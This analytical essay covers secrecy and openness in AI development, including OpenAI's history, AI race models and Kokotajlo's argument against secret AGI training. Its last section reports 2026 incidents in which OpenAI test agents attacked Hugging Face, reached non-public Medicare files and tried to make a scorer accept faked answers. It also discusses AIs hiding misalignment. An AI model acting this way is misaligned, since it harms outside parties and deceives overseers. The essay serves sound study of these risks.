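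Within a few weeks another founder, Ilya Sutskever, was arguing in private for eventual secrecy. He made the argument in an email that InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails* dates to 2 January 2016. If AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough computing power to build the unsafe kind (passage reproduced in Willison 2024). He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup", according to The Independent's *OpenAI fight spills out into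 public as company releases emails*.

Sutskever's safety argument is essentially the one Alexander had published sixteen days earlier. Sutskever's remark about recruitment gives the selfish reason for publishing that Bostrom later described. OpenAI's early openness was weak evidence of good intentions, because it helped OpenAI at the time and at least one founder already expected to end it.

According to its own timeline, OpenAI announced a for-profit company within the non-profit in March 2019. It still published the details of GPT-3 the following year, but now it keeps most of its methods private. Sutskever's safety argument and a wish to protect profits would each be a reason to stop publishing, so outsiders cannot tell from the change alone how much each mattered.

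Musk sued in 2024, and the case went to trial in April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer accused Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman of stealing "a charity whose mission was the safe, open development of artificial intelligence". Musk's "Yup" makes it harder to believe that he had always expected full openness, though OpenAI released the email during its dispute with him and had an interest in choosing messages that helped its case. The jury did not settle the question, but found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), and the judge dismissed his claims.

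### Whether outsiders can judge a developer's values

The trial produced evidence of how hard it is to judge the people in charge, even from inside. OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive in 2023. Helen Toner, then a board member, testified about a pattern of behaviour concerning his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever, also on the board, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Click2Houston, 2026). Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman returned five days later, after employees protested, and Sutskever came to regret helping to remove him.

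Altman told the court that he was an honest person. Even if he did tell colleagues different things, that is not the same as having bad aims for AI. But these people worked with him, could question him and could dismiss him, and they still disagreed about whether to trust him. Outsiders who have only a company's public statements are in a much worse position to judge. This counts against the 2011 commenter's belief that people would see through bad developers who pretended to be good.

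People also disagree about which aims are good. When OpenAI was founded, the philosopher Patrick Lin asked who gets to define the "good outcome for all" that it promised (quoted in Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015). He noted that some of its backers were known for libertarian views that the wider public might not share. Harmful aims may also be ordinary. In 2016, Hibbard most feared AI that subtly persuades people in conversation on behalf of paying clients, as a natural extension of advertising. The companies responsible might see nothing wrong with this.

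A developer's values may also change with its owners. OpenAI's timeline says that in autumn 2017 Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and to be chief executive, and that the other founders refused because this would go against the mission. The founders had considered a similar plan, under which Musk would have appointed four members of a twelve-seat board and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had one seat each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk told jurors that his majority stake was meant to shrink quickly. Either way, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2015 because of its founders' values could not have known who would control it two years later.

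Hibbard's answer was to make developers show the public what they are building, rather than rely on Dr. Good's good intentions. OpenAI's voluntary openness could not serve this purpose for long, because the people whom outsiders needed to check could decide when to end it.

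## How competition and hidden information change the effort spent on safety

In the five-developer example, the chance of a fatal mistake was fixed at one half. A developer can lower that chance by testing for longer, but a rival may use the time to overtake it. How careful a developer is willing to be therefore depends on how close its rivals are, how much it minds losing to them, and what it knows about them, and secrecy can change all three.

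### A race in which teams can skip precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

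A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, and they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a team that drops all its precautions gains one point. A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of that gain, or two months if full precautions would take ten.

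Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

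s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without losing its place, so it chooses s = min(1, D/e). Armstrong and colleagues give the same result, though they state it with only a brief justification and leave out the inequality. With an enmity of 0.8, it works out as follows:

| Lead (D) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
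| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% |

In the top row, the runner-up could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.05, which would be worth about 0.05 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.25 × 0.2, also 0.05, so the runner-up has nothing to gain by overtaking. But because the runner-up keeps its own safety at 0.05, the leader would lose if it took any more precautions. Both teams would prefer the leader to be more careful, but neither can bring this about alone.

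### What the teams know about one another

To compare the risk under different conditions, Armstrong and colleagues give each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in skill usually matter more than anything a team could gain by skipping precautions. They then work out how n teams would behave in three settings:

- With no information, teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own. Each chooses s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.
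- With private information, each team knows only its own capability and chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to 1.
- With public information, everyone knows everything, and the leader chooses min(1, D/e) as before.

These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give when enmity is 0.8:

| µ | Teams | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 1 | 5 | 75% | 80% | 79% |
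| 3 | 2 | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| 3 | 5 | 25% | 40% | 47% |
| 6 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 13% |
| 6 | 5 | 0% | 2.8% | 28% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception is the private setting when µ is high, where going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 3.0% to 2.8%. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

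Complete ignorance is the safest setting throughout. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race or only add risk to a race it would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That description fits companies poorly now that they can run one another's models through the same tests, so the comparison between private and public information matters more.

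Neither private nor public information about capabilities is always safer, because the effect of knowing a rival's capability depends on how close that rival is. For example, with two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.8, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5 under private information, whatever its rival's capability. Under public information, it can take full precautions if its rival's capability is 0.1. If its rival's capability is 0.85, it cuts its safety level to about 0.06, and the chance of disaster is almost 94%.

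When µ is large, the second effect is stronger. A private race is dangerous only if every team is weak, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. The probability that the top two teams are close, which is enough to make a public race dangerous, falls only in proportion to 1/µ. For two teams with an enmity of 0.8, a public race becomes riskier than a private one once µ passes about 1.5. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". But under their formulas, public information is safer if enmity is less than 1 and µ is small enough.

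### How openness uses up the leader's time

In the model, information means knowing how capable the other teams are. A developer that publishes its methods also makes the other teams more capable, which shrinks D and may enable new teams to compete. According to the model, both effects usually make a disaster more likely.

Bostrom makes the same argument without mathematics. If developers share their algorithms and code, more of them will be close behind the leader. He describes two kinds of precaution that the leader could then no longer take without risking its lead.

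Competition can make it harder for a developer to pause for safety work. Suppose developers can only design and test a method of controlling an AI once the rest of it works, and that this takes six months. A leader whose rivals are three months behind would lose its lead by pausing to do this, perhaps to a developer that skips it. When more developers are near the front, one of them is more likely to skip the work, and it is harder for all of them to agree to do it.

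Some precautions make an AI less useful. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead of the rest could accept this for a while, and use the time to find a better method or reach a global agreement that stops others from launching faster, more dangerous systems.

Under the formula for the lead given earlier, a leader that stops improving its system has an m of 0, so its lead shrinks by 1 + k months in every month of the pause. A six-month pause uses up six months of lead if nothing leaks, and nine if rivals also recover half a month of the leader's earlier progress each month. If a leading American company had only Chinese rivals, which are about seven months behind, it could pause for six months and stay just ahead if very little leaked, but its American rivals are much closer than that.

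Bostrom was less worried about openness during the technology's early years. Ideas published then would probably have spread to everyone before the final stage anyway, so publishing them does little to reduce the eventual leader's lead.

### How openness might make a race safer

The leader's safety depends on D/e, so openness can also help if it lowers enmity. Bostrom expects developers to care less about speed if they know they will share the benefits of AI no matter who builds it first. He suggests they could own shares in one another, do joint research or promise to collaborate. Openness about their goals might also help them trust one another. Armstrong and colleagues similarly say that teams who hide what they know may find it harder to reach an agreement.

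With a lead of 0.2, lowering enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5. But if openness halved the lead as well as the enmity, the leader's safety would stay at 0.25. So the model shows that openness is dangerous if it brings developers closer together in capability faster than it reduces their fear of one another's success, not that it is dangerous in itself.

Publishing safety techniques could also help. Suppose a published technique halves the time that precautions take, so that a team's score becomes c − 0.5s. The 2013 model doesn't include this, but the same reasoning gives s = min(1, 2D/e). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 50%. This supports the kind of openness that Bostrom favours, as long as publishing the technique does not reveal too much else.

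### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues describe their model as simple, and some of its simplifications favour secrecy.

In the model, each team's capability is fixed from the start, and no team learns anything from another. A secretive leader therefore keeps its whole lead while it takes precautions. Real rivals, however, learn from each other's work and can buy more chips.

The model also assumes that teams know exactly how safe they are, and that there will be no disaster if the leader chooses s = 1. Suppose instead that a leader with a lead of 0.8 takes every precaution it can think of, but those precautions work only half the time. The chance of disaster is then 50%, while the formula gives zero. A long lead gives a developer time to look for problems, but it may not look for the right ones.

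Precautions always slow a team down in the model. In the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, a commenter suggested that an AI may have to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. Customers may also prefer a safer product. Precautions that make an AI more effective or easier to sell would not set a team back in the race, so the model would overstate how much competition reduces them. But an AI can be reliable enough to sell and still be dangerous in ways that don't show up in everyday use, and competition may do little to encourage precautions against those dangers.

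Finally, the model assumes that the race has a single winner, that the most capable team always wins, and that only the winner's precautions matter. Later models relax these assumptions, and some of the conclusions change.

### Races that depend partly on luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the basic structure of the 2013 model but allowed the weaker side to win by luck. Two states choose how much safety to give up for speed. If one state's score is g points higher than the other's, its chance of winning is

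1 / (1 + exp(−m × g)).

Here m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small advantage wins it. It is separate from the m in the earlier formula, which was the research speed-up. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. With an advantage of 0.2, a state has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, about 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20.

When m is extremely high, this model becomes the 2013 model, and the leader again chooses min(1, D/e). Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with Armstrong and colleagues that enmity makes states less careful, and also find that having no information is never riskier than having private information.

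Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is high, teams are safer if they don't know one another's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only in decisive races. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, making capabilities public increases risk when m is above 6 and reduces it when m is below 6. For these values, the 2013 formulas, which describe the extreme case where luck plays no part, give a risk of about 49.5% whether or not capabilities are public, so secrecy about them gives almost no protection even in that case.

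The reversal happens because close rivals are the main danger in a public race, and luck affects them the most. If two states are level and the better score always wins, each can gain a lot by cutting safety slightly. They gain little from that cut when luck decides much of the outcome, so both become more careful. Luck changes the behaviour of states with private information less, because they usually weren't reacting to a close rival.

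The case for hiding capabilities therefore depends on how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be less decisive in the early stages of a field, when nobody knows what will work, and more decisive near the end or when the technology improves on an existing one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their work on nuclear fission. By 1942, the British and American governments were much more confident that a bomb could work. The Americans went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had shown that this was improbable, but they remained worried until after the test.

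This example suggests that openness about capabilities is best early on and becomes more dangerous as the goal gets closer. Today's leading AI models are mostly improvements on earlier ones, which would suggest a fairly decisive race. But nobody knows how much research is left before an AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody has measured m.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter, since a state that loses may still run dangerous tests along the way. In their model, the more the loser's precautions matter, the less careful everyone is, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This is a reason to worry about open competition even if nobody publishes anything. If five companies each use powerful AI internally, an accident at the one in fifth place could hurt everyone.

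A careful state may also become less careful if its rival minds a disaster less. The rival takes fewer precautions, and the careful state responds by taking fewer too. Emery-Xu and colleagues have autocracies and democracies in mind, but the same could happen to a cautious company with a reckless competitor.

### When a leader can buy restraint

A leader can share some of its discoveries with a laggard and keep the rest secret. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, studies a bargain in which the laggard receives such discoveries and agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons get this help in return for promising not to build any. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons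 and only nine have done so, although alliances with nuclear powers also explain some of that restraint.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race doesn't work, because neither side can trust the other to keep the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If it pays in instalments, the leader will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard will expect this and refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise.

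A leader and a laggard can make a deal only if the gap between them is the right size. When ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, the leader can persuade the laggard to drop out if the laggard is far enough behind. When both ordinary advances and final victory are worth a lot, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. It can also be too close, presumably because it then has too good a chance of winning to give up. Neither side needs to be certain that the other is keeping its promise.

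In the 2013 model, sharing knowledge would shrink D and make a disaster more likely. Stafford and Trager reach a different result because, in their model, the laggard gives something up in exchange for the knowledge. A developer that publishes its methods online, however, helps every rival, including those that have promised nothing. A completely secret project would also struggle to make this bargain, because the laggard would not know what it was being offered or how far behind it was.

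A large lead may also be less safe than the 2013 model suggests. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a laggard would use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a 2021 model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A laggard desperate to avoid defeat may gamble on an unsafe system because it has no other way to win.

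### Rivals who assume the worst

All these models start with a race already under way. Critics of racing point out that secrecy can help start one, because a rival that cannot see a developer's progress may assume that the developer is far ahead.

Something like this happened in the 1950s. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The Soviet Union hoped that the United States would believe it had fallen far behind and give up. But the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans learned that the estimates were wrong, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They went on to build more than a thousand by 1965.

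Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this by credibly revealing what it had. They also give an example of openness having the opposite effect: when the Soviet Union demonstrated its abilities by launching the satellite Sputnik, the United States sped up a programme it had not been treating as urgent. Neither case settles what would happen with AI. In the missile case, the Americans were reacting to false boasts as well as to secrecy, and they kept building long after they knew the truth.

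Fear of a hidden rival also drove the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, a post on Eric Drexler's blog, warns of similar misunderstandings over AI, in which one side may see aggression in what the other considers a sensible hedge.

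*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If they are right, China has a strong reason to attack or sabotage an American project before it succeeds. China has less reason to attack if it can steal the project's research, but then it will keep up and the United States will have gained little. An AI powerful enough to defeat the Chinese military would also seriously endanger Americans if its developers lost control of it, or if the few people in charge of it turned it against everyone else.

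Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 2 | 1 |

If you are sure that the other country will hold back, holding back is better for you too, because it is worth 10 and racing is worth 2. If you are sure it will race, racing is better, because it is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. If you think it will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to you and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so a little trust is enough with these payoffs. If holding back together were worth only 3, p would have to be above 50%.

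The payoffs are invented, so the 11% figure can't be applied to the real United States and China. But the calculation shows that in a trust dilemma, a country that wants to hold back may still race if secrecy keeps it from knowing what its rival is doing.

In a similar example of theirs, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence if it built one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it regards both outcomes as equally terrible, it will build one. But if it had good evidence that the chance of China building one was only 5%, it would do better to hold back.

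In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with a less hopeful set of payoffs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work.) In their first table, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that a race would be much more dangerous than its supporters admit, so they lower each side's payoff when both race from 2 to 1.

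That change is not enough to stop the race, because a country still does better by racing, whatever its rival does. To escape the dilemma, they also need to show that a country gains less than it hopes by racing alone. If it gained less than 3, it would prefer to hold back when its rival did. They give reasons to doubt that the prize is so large. An AI slightly better than its rivals may not give its owner a decisive advantage, even if a far better one would. A rival that is falling behind could also steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it.

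Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race would itself make developers more secretive, since each would want to stop the others from copying its ideas. The public would then find it harder to hold developers to account, and governments would have less time to pass laws or negotiate treaties. Safety researchers would also have less time. If AI progress doubled in speed, they would have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaced it. Much of their work consists of tests meant to show when a system is too dangerous to use, but these do little good if a developer feels unable to stop when a system fails them.

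In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a country that races could be overtaken by its rival, provoke a war or lose control of its AI. They point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often inaccurate. Two countries could therefore go to war, each believing that it was likely to win. Openness would only partly solve this, because even if both sides published all their test results, they might still disagree about what the results meant for a war.

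Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet committed to a race to superintelligence. If they are right, a secret American project could turn China into the rival it was meant to beat. But holding back without checking what China was doing would be a serious risk for the United States if the researchers are wrong.

None of these papers calls for developers to publish their methods. Above all, a nervous government needs to know whether its rival is building a superintelligence, and it could learn that without learning how the rival's models work. Katzke and Futerman expect that other countries could spot such a large project from its data centres. Inspections might reveal military secrets, and that risk is a common reason arms-control agreements fail. Katzke and Futerman think countries could reduce it by keeping the computers that train the most advanced AI separate from those that run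 AI for the military.

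## Who finds mistakes when development is secret

A developer with a long lead has time for precautions, but it can correct only the mistakes that somebody notices. When a company releases a model, many outsiders use it in ways its makers never tried, and some of them publish the faults they find. Only the developer's staff and invited guests can look for faults in a secret system. They depend on the developer for their pay or access, and they report problems to managers who may have a deadline to meet. If the managers dismiss a warning, nobody outside can challenge the decision.

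### A few dozen people checking an AGI

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train an AGI before 2030, and that its existence will at first be a closely guarded secret. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, while they use the system to automate their research, because they would fear a public backlash, stronger competition and being shut down. The leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off its funding.

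In this scenario, a few dozen people check whether the latest systems can be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and a few people from the US executive branch reads their reports and decides which concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the White House about the project even if its leaders have bad intentions. If the President didn't know, a whistleblower might get the project closed, whereas a President who already knew and approved would see the whistleblower as a traitor. Outside experts could help judge the evidence, but the White House would invite very few because any of them might leak information.

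The same small group would have to decide what the AI should do if the people controlling it became corrupt. The group might also have to choose whether to redesign the AI so that researchers could read its thoughts, which would make it less capable. If the AI's research reached a conclusion that embarrassed people in power, the group could accept the conclusion or retrain the AI until it stopped stating it.

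Kokotajlo's first objection to this arrangement is that it would probably lead to a loss of control. Some failures of alignment (giving an AI the goals its developers intend) cause the system to hide them. Developers can find and fix the others, but a single hidden failure could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its developers and they have trusted it with important work. He compares this with rocketry, where SpaceX has well-understood physics and detailed simulations, yet its Starship rockets kept blowing up. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will have after training. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is aligned.

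He also objects that even if they aligned the AI, a tiny group would hold unprecedented power and might use that power to take over the government. Less dramatically, they might ask the AI how to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made along the way. The people who knew most about a mistake would then have a strong reason to hide it, and could use a very capable AI to do so.

One kind of misalignment on his list would be especially hard for insiders to find. The AI does exactly what its creators wanted, but they were vain, selfish or careless about risk, and it has inherited their faults. Tests that compare its behaviour with its creators' wishes won't reveal the problem. Hiring more reviewers won't help much either if the creators choose them.

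### Why Kokotajlo stopped favouring secrecy

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity. He expected it to cause an intense race, which somebody would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI to seize power. He thought the best protection was for well-intentioned people to build AGI first.

He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret project, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Secrecy would then mainly keep the American public from knowing about the project. He has also become less confident that well-intentioned people would resist the temptation to abuse their power.

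He had also been thinking of openness as a choice between publishing everything and hiding everything. He now proposes a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and can criticise the people making the decisions. Scientists can study the models and challenge the developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Terrorists still cannot get the weights. Chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret, and their companies would commit to measures such as these:

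- Once its models reach a certain level on agreed tests, a company publishes the best scores of its internal systems.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model the company is using internally.
- The company publishes its safety case, keeps it up to date and invites comments.
- Employees can criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety case and studying the models. How much that helps depends on how hard the mistakes are to see. Suppose, purely for illustration, that reviewers work independently and each has the same chance of noticing a particular flaw. These are the chances that at least one of them finds it:

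| Reviewers | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 95% | 3% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A tenfold increase in testers is nearly enough to find the easier flaw, but the harder one takes many more. The table overstates how much extra testers help, because people who run the same tests tend to miss the same things, and an AI that conceals a flaw may conceal it from everyone. Outsiders who can only send questions to a model may also be much less likely to find a flaw than an employee who can see how the company trained it.

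The drawbacks of the compromise depend on whether rivals are racing as fast as they can. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is. If they are right, announcing an AGI could start the race that Kokotajlo believes is already happening. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thinks people exaggerate this drawback, and he says he is not confident in his conclusions.

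A commenter on the post doubted that publicity would spread power. If a company tried to let the public decide an AI's goals, the commenter expected the government to take control, or a badly designed vote to produce a nearly random result. Even if publicity didn't spread power, the extra reviewers might still find the flaws.

### Errors that powerful people protect

Kokotajlo worries about months of secrecy. In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989) asked what secrecy does to military technology over a long peacetime rivalry. He did not object to hiding submarines' positions, and he agreed that secrecy is essential in war. He also admitted that researchers like him have a strong bias towards openness, because they are rewarded for publishing.

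Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Kantrowitz held that science progresses by trying out ideas and eliminating errors. Secrecy makes both harder. Someone with an unusual idea usually has to win support outside an organisation before its managers will listen, which is difficult if nobody outside may hear about it. People can correct ordinary errors without embarrassing anyone important, but powerful people protect "cherished errors" for the sake of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack these errors in journals and at meetings, whereas in a secret project the dispute becomes political and the side with more influence wins. Kantrowitz thought openness mattered most for large advances, because those depend on discoveries that nobody can plan.

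He thought that secrecy also harms public decisions. His example was President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. Its success depended on whether the Soviet Union could fool it with decoys, but the government classified the work on such countermeasures, so the public could only choose which expert to believe. Secrecy can also make people distrust their government. The classification specialist Arvin Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that unnecessary secrecy about fallout from nuclear tests probably did much to make Americans stop trusting the Atomic Energy Commission.

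Kantrowitz wanted governments to fund open research on the same questions as their secret work, done by people with no access to the secrets. He did not ask governments to publish the secret work itself. Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, had objected to open research on codes because it might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz pointed out that if a few mathematicians working in the open could find weaknesses that other countries' secret agencies had missed, they might also find some that the NSA had missed.

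Kantrowitz's argument about decay over time is harder to assess. Reagan's 1982 order on secrecy barred officials from classifying information to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassing mistakes, and Kantrowitz took this list as a summary of what people use secrecy for. He believed that the habit of using secrecy in these ways spread slowly from person to person. An organisation newly set up in an emergency could therefore work well in secret for a short time, as American wartime laboratories did.

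A sympathetic reviewer of the essay noted that it offers few examples, and that private companies routinely develop products in secret without the failures it predicts. Another reader replied that the NSA and the big defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important method of attacking codes, years before academics did. Both agreed that secrecy has drawbacks, and that the main uncertainty is whether they grow with time. If they stay about the same, a government could reasonably accept them for as long as secrecy brings larger benefits. The reviewer suspected that an organisation would find this hard to judge from inside, because the benefits come quickly and the damage builds up slowly.

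A secret burst of AI research might last only a year, which is probably too short for the slow decay that Kantrowitz described. But a developer can be attached to a mistake from the first day. A company that has spent billions of dollars on one training method already has a reason to ignore warnings that the method is unsafe. Outsiders could look for the same fault in open-weights models, as Kantrowitz would have suggested, but they would miss any fault that appears only in more capable systems.

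### Who knew what in the summer of 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI give unusually exact dates for when people learned of a mistake. Both involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the other, an agent researching medical spending reached non-public files behind a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

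| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using the internet without permission | That team |
| 18 June | An agent reaches the non-public Medicare files | Apparently nobody |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
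| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents | OpenAI, and the public a day later |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare case | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the website | The agency, a day later |
| 24 September | Australia's prime minister announces the breach | The public |

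The two earliest warnings became public only when OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In the report, OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals could, in hindsight, have led it to respond sooner. About eight weeks passed between the first warning and the day OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

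On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

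The Medicare case took much longer to come out. OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording it, then wrote to a public inbox that the agency checked once a day. The message came 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The prime minister's office heard nine days after that, according to government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In the meantime, OpenAI published six reports about misbehaving models and left this case out, though its reporting rules allow a slower process when a third party is involved.

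OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not emailed, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia is also investigating why its security agencies did not notice the breach, KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reported.

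Hugging Face discovered the attack on it before OpenAI did, but the Medicare breach came to light only because OpenAI searched its own records. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents of this kind. An outside victim can check a secretive developer, but only if the victim is good at security. Otherwise, whether and when others learn of an incident depends on how hard the developer looks for it and how soon it tells people.

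OpenAI also let three outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack, and they describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which does AI safety research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and studied the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning in May. OpenAI could remove information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

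Even on those terms, the investigators corrected OpenAI's account of why the attack happened. OpenAI (2026) had first said that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. Forlini reports that the investigators found the agents already had a way to produce answers. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept those answers as honest work. A developer that believed the first explanation might lock up the answers and go on trusting scores that its agents were learning to fake.

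These companies have rivals, customers and journalists watching them, so the incidents show the harm late discovery can do, but not how a single secret project would behave. Such a project might test its systems more slowly because nobody was about to overtake it. It might also persuade or order a victim to keep quiet, which OpenAI could not do to Hugging Face. And it would have no competitors to learn from, whereas in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

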